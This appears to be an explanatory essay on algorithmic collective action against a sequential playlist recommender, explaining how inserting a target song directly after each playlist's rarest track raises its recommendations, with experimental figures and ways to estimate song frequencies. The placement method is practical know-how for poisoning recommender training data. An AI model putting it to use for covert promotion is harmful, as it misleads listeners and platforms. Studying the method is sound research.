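# Why rarely played items can be pushed up in recommendation models by small, well-placed changes to training sequences

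## How a playlist recommender learns, and how a song gets onto its list

A recommender system is software that selects the few items a particular person is likely to want from a catalogue too large to browse. Music streaming services run several, including one for automatic playlist continuation, which takes a listener's ordered list of songs and proposes songs to follow. The model behind that feature learns from playlists that listeners have already made, so anyone who adds a song to a playlist also slightly changes the model's training data.

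The effect of that change depends heavily on where in the playlist the song goes. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, took a playlist model that the French service Deezer has used and trained it on a public set of one million Spotify playlists, after adding one new song to a small share of them. When they put the song at the same early position in about 200 playlists, the model recommended it for none of the 10,000 playlists kept aside for testing. The model recommended it for roughly 46 of the 10,000 when they added it the same number of times but placed it directly after the least common song in each playlist.

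### One playlist, many training examples

The Deezer model is a sequential recommender, which uses an ordered list of earlier items to predict which items a user will want next. Bendada, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2023), in *A Scalable Framework for Automatic Playlist Continuation on Music Streaming Services*, train it on l − 1 examples from each playlist of l songs. A playlist A, B, C, D yields three examples: B after A, C after A and B, and D after A, B and C. In each example, the earlier songs are the context and the song that follows is the right answer.

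If a new song T, the target, is inserted between B and C, the playlist yields four examples, and T is the answer in only one of them, where the context is A, B. In the next two examples, T is only part of the context and helps to predict C and D. A single insertion therefore gives the model one example of when to recommend T, and T's position determines the context in that example. If T came at the end of the playlist, the context would be A, B, C, D. There would be no such example if T came first, because the procedure never trains the model to predict a first song. This explains why the opening slot failed in the Deezer experiment, but not why slots a little further in failed equally.

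Some systems train the model to predict only the last item of each sequence, so a target in the middle is never an answer, however many sequences contain it. One remedy is prefix splitting, which turns the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 into the shorter sequences 1, 2 and 1, 2, 3 as well as the full one, so that every item except the first comes last in one of them. Dang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Attention to Sequence Split*, examined the code of 17 published sequential recommenders and found ten that split sequences in this or a similar way without mentioning it in the paper. When they removed the splitting, the accuracy of most of the ten fell by more than 40%. Their explanation is that splitting evens out the training data and makes low-frequency items the answer more often. The way sequences are split can therefore determine whether the model learns anything from a rare item's few appearances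 about when to recommend it.

### Embeddings, attention and the score

The model represents each song by an embedding, a list of numbers (128 of them in the experiments by Bendada and colleagues), and computes an embedding of the same length for the context. A song's score for a context is the inner product of the two embeddings, which is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The formula is f(p, s) = ⟨h_p, h_s⟩, where h_p is the embedding of the context p and h_s is the embedding of the song s. For example, a song at (0.1, 0.2) and a context at (1, 0.5) give a score of 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2.

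This arithmetic is appealing because it is fast. Deezer can compute the song embeddings ahead of time, so when a listener asks for suggestions, the system only has to compute the playlist's embedding and score two million songs, which nearly always takes 12 milliseconds or less. The arithmetic also uses the same embedding for a song in every context, so changing that embedding changes the song's scores for every playlist.

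The model computes the context's embedding from the embeddings of the songs in it. The simplest method averages them, which ignores their order. The version that Deezer adopted can take order into account. It uses a Transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, whose central operation is attention. Kang and McAuley (2018) describe this operation in *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation*. At each place in the sequence, the network compares the item there with itself and with every earlier item, turns the resulting match values into weights that sum to one, and adds up the items' vectors in those proportions. For example, if three songs have match values of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

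Attention alone does not account for the order of items, so Kang and McAuley add a learned vector for each position. They also block links to later items so that the model cannot use the item it is meant to predict. Because earlier work had found that the last item is often the best clue to the next one, they give the most recent item a shortcut to the final layer. This suggests that the song placed immediately before a target song may influence its recommendation more than the rest of the playlist does.

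On the Spotify playlists, Bendada and colleagues hid the later songs of each test playlist and asked each model for 500 suggestions. The averaging model recovered 32.6% of the hidden songs and the Transformer 39.8%. In a live test on Deezer in April 2022, listeners who got the Transformer's suggestions added 70% more of them to their playlists than listeners who got the older system's. The older system resembled the averaging model but also had in-house rules about how often an artist or album could appear. Neither comparison isolates the effect of song order, since a Transformer is also a larger and more flexible model. Still, *MeloTune* (2026) describes next-item prediction from an ordered session as the dominant approach in music recommendation, and the *Sona Technical Report* (2026), on a system that Yandex Music tested on its smart speakers, treats choosing the next track as sequence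 generation.

### How training moves a score

Training at Deezer begins with matrix factorisation, a standard technique that computes starting embeddings from a table of which songs occur in which playlists. The table doesn't record order, so T's starting embedding is the same whether T sits third or thirtieth in a playlist.

Position begins to matter in the second stage, where training raises the score of the song that came next in each context and lowers the scores of songs sampled from outside the playlist. Researchers call this contrastive training because the model learns by comparing the right song with wrong ones. Training minimises a loss, which is −log σ(f) for the right song and −log(1 − σ(f)) for each sampled song, where σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) maps any score f to a value between 0 and 1.

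Differentiating the loss shows that a training example pushes the right song's score f upward with strength 1 − σ(f). This strength is 0.95 at a score of −3, 0.5 at 0, and 0.05 at 3. An example therefore pushes about twenty times as hard when the model scores the right song far too low as when it already scores the song well.

The push moves the song's embedding in the direction of the context's embedding. In the earlier example, the song is at (0.1, 0.2), the context is at (1, 0.5), and the score is 0.2, so the push is 0.45. With a step size of 0.5, the song's embedding moves to about (0.33, 0.31) and its score for this context rises to 0.48. Because the song has only one embedding, the same step also raises its score for a similar context at (0.8, 0.6) from 0.20 to 0.45, although the song never appeared there. For an unlike context at (−1, 0.5), the score falls from 0 to −0.17. In real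 training, the embeddings of the context songs and the attention weights move too, and examples in which the song serves as a wrong answer lower its scores. This simplified example still shows how one placement can raise a song's score for playlists that nobody edited.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner simplify all this to the working assumption that a well-trained model gives high scores to songs that often follow a context in the training data and low scores to the rest. Someone who relies on this assumption needs to know what is in the playlists, but not the model's internal numbers.

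### The cut-off

Services rank all the songs by score for each user and show only the K highest, the top-K list. *Breaking the Top-K Barrier* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) expresses this rule as a threshold, where each user's cut-off is the score of the item in place K. A higher score helps a musician only if it gets the song onto the list, because an item in place K + 1 gets no exposure from it.

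Suppose a catalogue has five songs and K = 3. Training then raises the score of T by 0.10 for one context and leaves the others unchanged.

| Song | Score before | Place before | Score after | Place after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.90 | 1 (shown) | 2.90 | 1 (shown) |
| B | 2.40 | 2 (shown) | 2.40 | 2 (shown) |
| C | 1.80 | 3 (shown) | 1.80 | 4 (not shown) |
| T | 1.75 | 4 (not shown) | 1.85 | 3 (shown) |
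| E | 0.60 | 5 (not shown) | 0.60 | 5 (not shown) |

T goes from no exposure to a full slot, and C loses its slot although its score has not changed. Adding the same 0.10 to E's score would not have changed E's exposure. Another 0.10 would raise T to 1.95 but leave it in third place.

The score rose only slightly, as scores do at every training step, and the jump came entirely from the rule that turns scores into a list. Yang and colleagues describe the difficulty this creates for training. Quality measures that look only at the top K items stay flat under almost every small change of score and then leap, so they don't indicate how to adjust the scores, and models train on smooth substitutes instead. Fairness measures can have the opposite problem of ignoring the cutoff. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) gives a three-item example in which one such measure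 assigns the places exposure weights of 1, 0.631 and 0.5, although the third weight should be zero if the service shows only two items.

Because a song gets onto a list only if its score passes the cut-off, someone promoting T can gain more from a large increase in a few contexts than from a small increase in many. Suppose T falls 0.09 short in each of ten contexts. Raising its score by 0.05 in all ten adds it to no lists, while raising it by 0.10 in five adds it to five. Training does not allow such precise control, and scores in similar contexts tend to rise together. T enters each list abruptly, but each context has its own cut-off. If T starts at many different distances below these cut-offs, the number of lists that include it grows gradually as its scores rise, with steep growth only where T is just below the cut-off in many contexts.

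In the offline test of Deezer's Transformer, the model suggested 500 songs for each of 10,000 test playlists. That made five million slots for a catalogue of about 2.3 million songs, but only 5.35% of the catalogue appeared even once. The live feature returns only 100 songs, and a phone screen shows five of them before the listener scrolls.

### Measuring success

To compare placements, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner count lists. Let α be the share of training playlists that someone has changed. Success, S(α), is the share of test playlists for which the target is somewhere in the top K. They draw the test playlists at random from unedited ones and give the model the first one to ten songs of each, so success measures what reaches listeners who took no part. Amplification then relates the gain to the effort:

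Amplification = (S(α) − S(0)) / α

S(0) is the share of test playlists that would have received the target anyway. This share is zero for a song that is new to the data.

If people add a new song to 100 of 100,000 training playlists (α = 0.001) and the trained model recommends it for 80 of 10,000 test playlists (a share of 0.008), the amplification is 0.008 / 0.001 = 8. If the model would have recommended the song for 20 of those 80 playlists without the edits, only the other 60 count, and the amplification is 6. For a new song, an amplification of 1 means that the share of test playlists for which the model recommends it equals the share of training playlists that contain it, and 0 means that the edits added no recommendations.

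Amplification can fall even as a campaign gets the song onto more lists. An amplification of 8 at α = 0.001 puts the song on 0.8% of lists, while an amplification of 5 at α = 0.01 puts it on 5%. The ratio is also coarse for very small groups. With 200 edited playlists in a million and 10,000 test playlists, one extra recommendation raises amplification by 0.5. Amplification also counts a slot at the bottom of the list the same as one at the top, so it is a poor guide to how many people will play the song.

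### Fake accounts and real collectives

Data poisoning means changing or adding training data to alter what a model does. In recommendation research, it usually involves fake accounts. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the standard case, in which attackers inject a group of crafted user profiles to promote, for instance, their own products. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) represents the training data as a table with one row for each user, to which the attacker adds rows for fake users. *IndirectAD* (2025) reports gains in exposure with fake profiles equal to only 0.05% of the user base.

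Fake listening is also common outside the laboratory, though royalties are the better documented motive. WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026) reports that a federal judge in New York sentenced the musician Michael Smith to 18 months in prison in October 2026. Smith used thousands of phony accounts to stream AI-generated songs and collected more than $8 million in royalties. He spread the plays over thousands of songs because a spike in any one of them might have alerted the services. CelebrityAccess' *Deezer Makes Its AI Detection Tech Available To The Music Industry* (2026) reports that Deezer classed 8% of all streams on its platform in 2025 as fraudulent. These cases show that people can run fake accounts on a large scale, but they are not evidence that the accounts changed anyone's recommendations.

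A collective, by contrast, is a group of real users who agree to change their own data for a shared goal. It edits existing rows of the table rather than adding new ones. In Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's simulations, each member may make at most one change to a playlist, here inserting one song, so that the playlist remains something its owner would want to hear. Organised fans already act together on a far larger scale. For *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) spent two years with 43 organisers from Chinese fan clubs, who direct large numbers of followers in campaigns to raise an idol's visibility. They also cite the South Korean service Melon, which in 2023 stopped counting muted plays in its rankings because K-pop fans were using them to push songs up. Such campaigns mostly target charts and trending lists, where volume matters, and their success there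 does not carry over directly to a model that learns from sequences. In the *CoSimRec* (2026) simulations, the effect of coordinated activity varied with the dataset and the recommender.

The two kinds of actor differ in who holds the accounts and why, but their playlists may look exactly alike. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that one person who controls many playlists, or an artist who is already popular, could use the same placements for private gain.

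## One million Spotify playlists: why counts for rare songs are easily shifted

A small group's influence on a recommender depends partly on how much other data the model has about the songs in the group's playlists, and for most songs it has very little. The Deezer experiments trained models on the Spotify Million Playlist Dataset, where researchers can see this scarcity by counting how often each song appears.

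### A catalogue that is mostly tail

Spotify released the dataset for a research competition in 2018. Spotify chose the playlists from more than four billion public ones, including only those that US users created between January 2010 and late 2017. The dataset contains 66,346,428 playlist entries, covering 2,262,292 different tracks by 295,860 artists (Zamani, Schedl and colleagues, 2018). The average playlist has 66 tracks.

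Tracks occur about 29 times on average, but the typical track occurs far less often. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found that close to half of all tracks occur only once, while Bendada and colleagues counted about 45,000 occurrences of the most frequent track. The roughly 1.1 million tracks that occur once make up only about 1.7% of the playlist entries. There are about as many of these tracks as playlists, so an average playlist contains roughly one song that no other playlist in the dataset has. Almost any group of playlist owners will have some of these songs in their playlists.

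The dataset is not a representative sample of Spotify playlists, and Spotify tells researchers not to treat it as one. According to *A Line in the Sand* (2018), a playlist qualified only if it had between 5 and 250 tracks, at least three artists and two albums, a follower other than its creator, and a title that enough other playlists shared. Spotify also filtered the playlists by hand and added some fictitious tracks. The dataset holds about one in 4,000 of the public playlists, so a song that occurs in it once may occur in thousands of playlists on the service. A model trained on this dataset would have only one playlist from which to learn about that song, even if the song is not obscure on Spotify.

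A complete streaming catalogue also has a long tail. Luminate's *2025 Year-End Music Report* (2026) counts 253 million tracks on audio streaming services at the end of 2025. Of these, 120.5 million had ten streams or fewer during the year, and 88% had 1,000 or fewer. The 541,000 tracks with between one million and 50 million streams each accounted for 49.4% of all listening. Those tracks are about 0.2% of the catalogue, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks* (2026). Sales were much less concentrated at one online retailer in the early 2000s. In *The Dynamics of Viral Marketing* (Leskovec, Adamic and Huberman, 2007), the top 20% of products made up about half of the purchases that came through the retailer's referral programme.

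The number of rarely played songs is still growing. On peak days in June 2026, more than half of the new tracks Deezer received were fully AI-generated, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI*, although such music accounted for only 1–3% of streams. Deezer excludes these tracks from its algorithmic recommendations, so they add to the catalogue without necessarily changing what its recommenders learn.

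Stream counts also overstate how many people listen to a rare track. In the listening histories that *Project Qualia* (2026) analyses, 44.5% of all plays were a listener's fiftieth or later play of the same track. A thousand streams can come from a few devoted fans, and even if those fans make playlists, the track may appear in only a few.

The same analysis suggests that a service could keep only tracks with at least ten different listeners, which would cut the catalogue from 30.4 million tracks to 2.2 million and lose just 16.4% of the plays. A model trained after such a cut would have no embedding for a song with five listeners, so nobody could use that song to steer the model. Bendada and colleagues used the whole Spotify dataset without this cut.

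### How the model spreads its recommendations

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner also measured how Deezer's model distributes exposure when nobody has interfered with the data. They used a Lorenz curve, a standard way to plot inequality. For artists ranked from least to most recommended, it plots the cumulative share of artists against the cumulative share of recommendations they receive. If every artist received the same number, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The more unequal the distribution, the further the curve falls below that diagonal.

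The Gini coefficient measures how far the curve sags below the diagonal. It is the area between the two, divided by the area under the diagonal. It is 0 when every artist receives the same number of recommendations and approaches 1 when one artist out of very many receives them all. If nine artists share 20 recommendations equally and a tenth artist gets 80, the coefficient is 0.7.

On the Spotify data, 80% of the model's recommendations went to 10% of artists. The split was the same in the example, but here the coefficient was 0.87 because exposure was also very uneven within the top tenth and among the remaining artists. For tracks, 15% received 80% of the recommendations, and the coefficient was 0.8.

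The track figure of 0.8 probably understates the inequality across the whole catalogue. If all the recommendations go to the 5.35% of the catalogue that appeared in the test by Bendada and colleagues, the coefficient for the full catalogue must be above 0.94, even if those tracks share the recommendations equally. The 0.8 therefore presumably covers only tracks that the model recommended at least once.

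Much of this concentration follows how often songs occur in the training data. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found that the model recommends frequent songs about 1.8 times as often as they occur there, a tendency called popularity bias. At that rate, a song in 2% of the training playlists would appear on 3.6% of the recommendation lists, or 360 of 10,000. Because the number of slots is fixed, this leaves fewer for other songs. In one comparison, 157 popular songs received an average of 361 recommendations each across the test playlists, while 2,784 rare songs averaged 0.09, or about one recommendation for every eleven songs.

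The cut-off can produce this bias even if the model estimates every probability correctly. If song A follows a particular context 5% of the time and each of 95 other songs follows it 1% of the time, a service that shows only one song would show A every time that context occurs. A song with a similar lead in many contexts appears on far more lists than its frequency would suggest.

Popularity bias makes a rare song harder to promote because the song itself appears infrequently, but the frequency of the songs around it creates an opportunity to promote it.

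### How much of a context a group can capture

Suppose that an anchor song occurs in n playlists, that a collective holds m of them, and that it inserts the target directly after the anchor in each. The target is now the next song in m of the n cases, a share of m/n. (If the anchor came last in some of the other playlists, nothing followed it there and the share is a little higher.)

A collective with 0.1% of the playlists would control 980 of the 980,000 used for training in the Deezer experiments. A song that occurs in 40,000 playlists would be in about 40 of the collective's. If the members place the target directly after it in all 40, the target follows the song in 40 of 40,000 cases, or 0.1%. Now suppose a song occurs in only five playlists, one of which belongs to the collective. A single insertion makes the target the next song in one of five cases, or 20%, which is 200 times the share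 with one fortieth of the insertions.

Whether the target is recommended depends on its rank among the possible next songs, and its share of the continuations limits how low that rank can be. At most five songs can each have a share of 20% or more, so a song with a 20% share ranks fifth or better. A share of 0.1% guarantees only a place in the first thousand. After the rare anchor, a model that simply reproduced these counts would put the target among the first five songs, which is as many as a phone screen shows on Deezer. After the popular anchor, the target might still make a list of 500, because a popular song is followed by a great many different songs, but the count alone would not guarantee it.

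### Why the group's rare songs are always overrepresented

A collective that holds 0.1% of the playlists can hold 20% of a song's occurrences, even though it would be expected to hold about 0.1% for any song, rare or common.

A collective that controls 0.1% of playlists holds, on average, 0.1% of the copies of a song that occurs in five playlists. If its members are a random sample, there is about a 99.5% chance that they own none of the five. In nearly all the remaining cases they own exactly one, which gives them a share of 20%. But the members choose anchors from their own playlists, so they always hold at least one copy of each anchor, and therefore at least 20% of the copies of any anchor that occurs five times.

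The effect fades as songs become more common. For a collective of 0.1%, the figures are as follows.

| Playlists that contain the song | Chance that the collective holds at least one | Average share if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 20% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.05% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.16% |
| 40,000 | almost 100% | 0.1% |

In every row, multiplying the chance by the share gives 0.1%. Luck hardly matters for the song in 40,000 playlists. The collective will usually hold between 28 and 52 copies, which is 0.07% to 0.13% of the total. But if a song is in fewer than 1,000 playlists, even one copy gives the collective more than 0.1%. In general, a song that occurs fewer than 1/α times, where α is the collective's share of all playlists, is overrepresented in the collective's playlists if it appears in any of them.

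Baumann and Mendler-Dünner describe the same effect by comparing how often a context occurs in the collective's playlists with how often it occurs in the whole training set. They attribute the higher frequency in the collective's playlists to chance in a finite sample. The song in five playlists occurs in one of the collective's 980, or about 0.1%, but in only 0.0005% of the full 980,000, so the ratio is again 200. Their placement strategy for small groups relies on this excess by putting the target after the rarest song in each playlist.

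A rare song appears in few playlists, so a small collective probably won't have any particular one, but it doesn't need a particular one. A collective with 0.1% of the playlists can expect to have about 50 of every 10,000 songs that occur five times, and a total of about 1,100 songs that occur only once.

### Rare targets and rare contexts

Rarity can describe the song that someone wants to promote or the songs around it, and the consequences differ.

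The model has seen few examples in which a rare target was the right answer, so each new example makes up a large part of what it learns about that target. If a song has been the right answer three times, three more examples double the evidence, but they would barely change the evidence for a song with 40,000. A short history is also a handicap, because the target lacks the examples that keep popular songs above the cut-off in many contexts, and doubling its few examples may still leave it far below. In some experiments on recommenders that ignore order, rare targets were harder to promote.

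A song inserted after a rare anchor gains a large share of the anchor's continuations because the data contain few others. If the anchor appears in five playlists, inserting the target after it in one of them gives the target a 20% share. This share is the same for a famous song as for an unknown one, since it doesn't depend on how often the target occurs elsewhere.

The Deezer experiments separate the target's rarity from the rarity of the songs before it, because the target is always a new song and only its placement varies. With about 200 insertions, the target reached 46 of 10,000 lists when placed after the least common songs, but gained nothing in fixed early positions. It was equally rare in both cases, so its own rarity cannot explain the difference. The target's rarity may still matter, since these runs never tested a song that was already popular.

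Placement has to be deliberate because a randomly chosen position rarely follows a rare track. Half of the tracks occur only once, but they fill just 1.7% of the entries, so a random position comes right after one of them about once in 60 attempts. Most of the time, the preceding song is a fairly common one that many other songs already follow in the data.

So far, "context" has meant only the last song before the target, but the model uses all the earlier songs. Whole contexts are much rarer than single songs. *Mixtape Application* (2016) examined the 25 most-played songs of users of Last.fm, a service that logs what people listen to. More than 90% of the song pairs in these lists appeared together for only one user, and just 1% for ten or more. A run of five or six songs in a fixed order will nearly always be unique.

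This is a problem for the m/n argument. If a model treated every complete context as a separate case, n would be 1 almost everywhere beyond the first few songs. Nearly any position would then capture its context completely, and always placing the promoted song sixth would work as well as placing it after a rare song. In the experiment, placing it sixth didn't work at all. The argument fits the results only if the model weights the last song much more heavily than the others. That is plausible for a sequential recommender, but the counts don't establish it.

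### What a count of one is worth

The 20% share correctly describes the edited data, but it is nearly useless for predicting what listeners would choose after that song because the sample is so small.

If a song follows the anchor with true probability p, its observed share in n playlists typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error. For p = 20%, this is 18 percentage points with 5 playlists and 0.2 points with 40,000. A song that follows a rare anchor once in five cases could be a natural successor or there by chance, and five playlists are too few to tell which. With so few playlists, one insertion can also matter a lot, because it counts as much as all the existing data on a successor seen only once.

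Good–Turing estimation shows more exactly how little a single occurrence means. Alan Turing devised the method during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. It estimates the total probability of the items a sample has missed as N₁/N, where N₁ is the number of different items that occur exactly once and N is the total number of observations. Many one-off items are a sign that the sample is far from complete.

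For the Spotify dataset, N₁ is about 1.1 million and N is about 66.3 million, which gives 1.7%. If Spotify drew more playlists in the same way, about one entry in 60 should be a song that the dataset doesn't contain. The estimate is rough because the method assumes independent draws, but people often add several songs from one album together.

The estimate is even higher for the rare anchor. If five different songs follow it in its five playlists, then N₁ and N are both 5 and the estimate is 100%, which means the next person to continue from that song will almost certainly choose one that has never followed it before. A model that gives each of the five observed successors a probability of 20% therefore assigns far too much probability to all of them, including the one that the collective planted.

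The method also corrects the counts of items that did occur. An item with r occurrences gets an adjusted count of r* = (r + 1)Nᵣ₊₁/Nᵣ, where Nᵣ is the number of items that occur exactly r times. If the number of songs that occurred twice were a third of the number that occurred once, a count of one would shrink to 2 × 1/3, or about 0.67. Because the correction depends only on the count, it lowers the model's confidence in genuine and planted single occurrences equally.

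Deezer's model must have applied what it learned from a few rare contexts to others with similar embeddings. If it kept a table of counts instead, capturing rare contexts would be almost useless, because those contexts hardly ever come up again. In the run with about 200 insertions, the model recommended the target for 46 of the 10,000 test playlists. If each anchor in that run occurred in five training playlists, only about ten of the test playlists would contain an anchor anywhere, and the visible part of a playlist would almost never end on one. Nearly all of the 46 recommendations must therefore have gone to listeners whose playlists did not end on an anchor.

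## Placing a song after a rarely played one: the first Deezer experiment

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner call the placement that produced those 46 recommendations DirLoF, short for direct targeting of low-frequency contexts. Each member of the collective finds the song in their playlist that occurs least often in the training set and puts the target directly after it. To learn how much this choice matters, the researchers compared DirLoF with simpler placements and varied the size of the collective, what it knows about song frequencies, and the model's settings. These experiments and tests of another strategy took 1,195 training runs of about six hours each.

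### The set-up

Each run randomly splits the million Spotify playlists into 980,000 for training, 10,000 for validation (checking the model's accuracy during training) and 10,000 for testing. The collective is a random sample of the training and validation playlists. Its share α ranges from 0.001% to 2%, or roughly 10 to 20,000 playlists. Each playlist counts as a separate user.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner limit each playlist to one change, measured by the Levenshtein distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. They call a strategy authentic if the distance between the old and the new playlist is at most 1. The distance between A, B, C and A, T, B, C is 1. Moving C to the front would break the rule, because it takes a deletion and an insertion.

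The target is always new to the data. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner ran each setting five times, with a new random split and a new collective each time, and reported the averages.

Drawing the collective at random avoids selection bias but makes the experiment less like a real fan campaign. Fans of one artist tend to have similar playlists, while a random sample might put the target next to country songs in one playlist and hip-hop in another, so the target's training examples have little in common. Real fans would give the model more consistent examples, which might get the target recommended more to similar listeners and less to others. The experiment cannot show which effect would be larger.

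### How long the lists were

A test playlist counts as a success if the target appears anywhere in the top K, so the results depend on K. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner explain in their preprint that the model suggests as many songs as are hidden in the test playlist, so K varies between playlists. If a playlist has 60 songs and the model sees the first eight, K is 52.

The published figures are consistent with this. Without any edits, the 157 popular songs averaged 361 recommendations each, the 2,784 rare ones averaged 0.09, and the other 2,246,756 songs averaged 0.29. That adds up to about 708,000 recommendations for 10,000 test playlists, or 71 per playlist. A fixed K of 50, 100 or 500 would have produced 500,000, one million or five million recommendations.

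An average of 71 is slightly higher than the full dataset would suggest. The mean playlist has 66 songs and the model is given 5.5 of them on average, which leaves about 61. The difference makes sense if the test used only playlists with at least 20 songs, as Bendada and colleagues did.

These lists are somewhat shorter than the 100 songs Deezer's live feature returns, but far longer than the five a phone screen shows at first. The target's chances of appearing are also very unequal, because the list for a test playlist with 200 hidden songs has 200 places, while the list for one with 12 has only 12.

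### Which song to follow

Suppose a member's playlist contains four songs that occur in 12,000, 850, 3 and 4,000 training playlists. DirLoF puts the target song after the third. The model then trains on one example in which the target is the correct next song after a context ending in this rare one, and it could learn a different next song from at most two other playlists.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner use the frequency of the last song as a stand-in for the frequency of the whole context. Ideally, the collective would look for a rare context, but almost every context of more than a few songs is unique, so counting whole contexts would not help it choose between them.

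Most members can easily find a rare song in their playlists. Bendada and colleagues report that about 60% of the songs in the dataset occur no more than twice. Playlists average 66 songs, so the rarest song in a playlist is usually much rarer than the typical one.

### What happened with other placements

The simpler placements use the same number of insertions but require no knowledge of the other songs. In one, each member puts the target at a random position. In others, every member puts it at the same position, such as sixth or last. The table shows the average amplification for three sizes of collective, with the standard deviation across the five runs in brackets.

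| Where the target goes | α = 0.02% | α = 0.1% | α = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the rarest song (DirLoF) | 22.82 (6.21) | 16.38 (7.37) | 10.73 (2.66) |
| Random position | 0.00 (0.00) | 3.36 (4.45) | 4.32 (2.90) |
| Random position among the first ten | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.03 (0.03) |
| Eighth | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.02 (0.04) | 0.07 (0.08) |
| First, second, fourth or sixth | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) |

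At 0.1%, or 980 training playlists, DirLoF got the target onto about 164 of the 10,000 test lists. Random placement got it onto 34, and the fixed early places got it onto almost none. The 0.02 for eighth place represents one recommendation in 50,000 lists across all five runs. Putting the target last also had little effect.

Random placement is the fairest comparison for DirLoF because both can put the target anywhere in the playlist, so the main difference is the choice of preceding song. With a fixed early position, the preceding song is usually more common than with DirLoF, but the target also comes near the start of the playlist. Random placement produced nothing at 0.02%, and DirLoF did about five times as well as random placement at 0.1% and 2.5 times as well at 0.2%.

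The failure of the early places is harder to explain. Test contexts contain one to ten songs, so a target in sixth place trains the model on a context length that occurs in about a tenth of the tests. A random position in a long playlist usually follows far more songs than any test context contains, yet only random placement across the whole playlist had any real success. Random placement sometimes puts the target after a rare song, but this doesn't explain the difference unless rare songs are much less common near the start of playlists. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner report the gap without explaining it, and it suggests that the effect of a position depends on more than the rarity of the preceding song.

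As the collective grows, DirLoF puts the target in more lists, but its amplification declines. The target reached 46 lists with a 0.02% collective, 164 with 0.1% and 215 with 0.2%. In a workshop version of the study, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner report that a 1% collective reached 6% of lists, which would be 600 of 10,000. That is about thirteen times as many lists as the 0.02% collective reached, with a collective fifty times as large. One likely reason is that the target has only one embedding, which cannot move towards thousands of unrelated contexts at once. For large collectives, placing the target before a popular song works better.

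### How much the runs differed

The same strategy had very different results from run to run. At 0.1%, DirLoF averaged 164 lists, with a standard deviation of 74. If the runs had differed only in which playlists landed in the test set by chance, the standard deviation would be about 13. Most of the variation must therefore come from the training process and from which playlists the collective held.

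With only five runs, the averages are imprecise. A conventional 95% interval for DirLoF at 0.1% runs from about 7 to 26. The advantage over random placement is more secure, since the gap is about 3.4 times its standard error at 0.1% (a gap of 13) and about eight times at 0.02% (a gap of 22.8).

For random placement at 0.1%, the standard deviation of the amplification is larger than the average. Two runs with an amplification of 8.4 and three with zero would produce nearly the same figures. The experiment averages over five models, but a real campaign would depend on the one model that the service trains, so a collective that relies on random placement may get a moderate result or nothing at all.

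### Twenty-five times and forty times

The study's two main figures use different baselines. It reports an amplification of up to 25 relative to the share of playlists that the collective edited. It also reports that the target received 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that occurs equally often in the training data.

The number 40 is larger than 25 because the model recommends ordinary songs of that frequency less often than they occur. Dividing 25 by 40 gives 0.625, so an average song in this group appears on about 0.6 times as many test lists as expected from its training frequency. If 245 training playlists contain the target, an amplification of 25 puts it on about 62 of 10,000 lists, compared with one or two for an average ordinary song in 245 playlists.

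Baumann and Mendler-Dünner give inconsistent sizes for the collective. The abstract of their conference paper links the figure of 40 to collectives with less than 0.01% of the training data. The introduction gives 60 playlists (about 0.006%) for both figures, while the results section gives 0.025% (about 245 playlists) for both. The number 60 also appears in their workshop version, although the collectives there supposedly ranged from 0.03% to 3%, which would exclude a group that small.

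The 0.025% figure is the most credible because it appears next to the detailed results and fits the measured amplification of 22.8 at 0.02%. With 60 playlists, an amplification of 25 would correspond to about 15 of 10,000 lists, and each additional list would raise the amplification by 1.6. This is possible, but the tabulated results don't cover a collective of that size. The safer claim is that a few hundred playlists were enough.

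To show what the effect might be worth, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner imagine an artist who earns $40 from 10,000 streams at $0.004 each. An amplification of 25 would raise this to $1,000. They call the example purely illustrative, and it should not be used as a forecast because amplification compares new recommendations with edited playlists, not new streams with old ones. The calculation also assumes that listeners play the song as readily when the model recommends it as when they choose it themselves.

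### What the collective needs to know

DirLoF requires information that a collective's own playlists don't contain. A collective with 980 training playlists can expect to hold about one copy of a song that occurs in 1,000 playlists overall. It may also hold one copy of a song that occurs nowhere else. Both songs have a count of one within the collective, but other playlists would supply 999 competing examples for the first song and none for the second.

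The results so far assume that the collective knows every song's exact frequency in the training set. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner also tested collectives that could see only part of the data. A 1% collective that could also see 1% of the playlists outside its control achieved about 30% of the full amplification. When it could see 10% of them, it achieved more than half.

A small sample is a poor guide because it misses most rare songs. A 1% sample of playlists has a 95% chance of missing a song that occurs five times and about a 61% chance of missing one that occurs fifty times. The collective would usually find neither song in the sample, so it could not tell which to choose. A 10% sample separates them much better, since it has a 59% chance of missing the first song but only about a 0.5% chance of missing the second.

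A collective can also use stream counts, which Spotify displays even for obscure songs. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner used the counts as they stood in 2024 to rank songs in playlists from 2010 to 2017. Despite the gap of at least seven years, a 1% collective achieved over 85% of the full amplification, and a 0.1% collective achieved about half. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner regard these results as a lower bound, because they expect current counts to work better against a model trained on current playlists.

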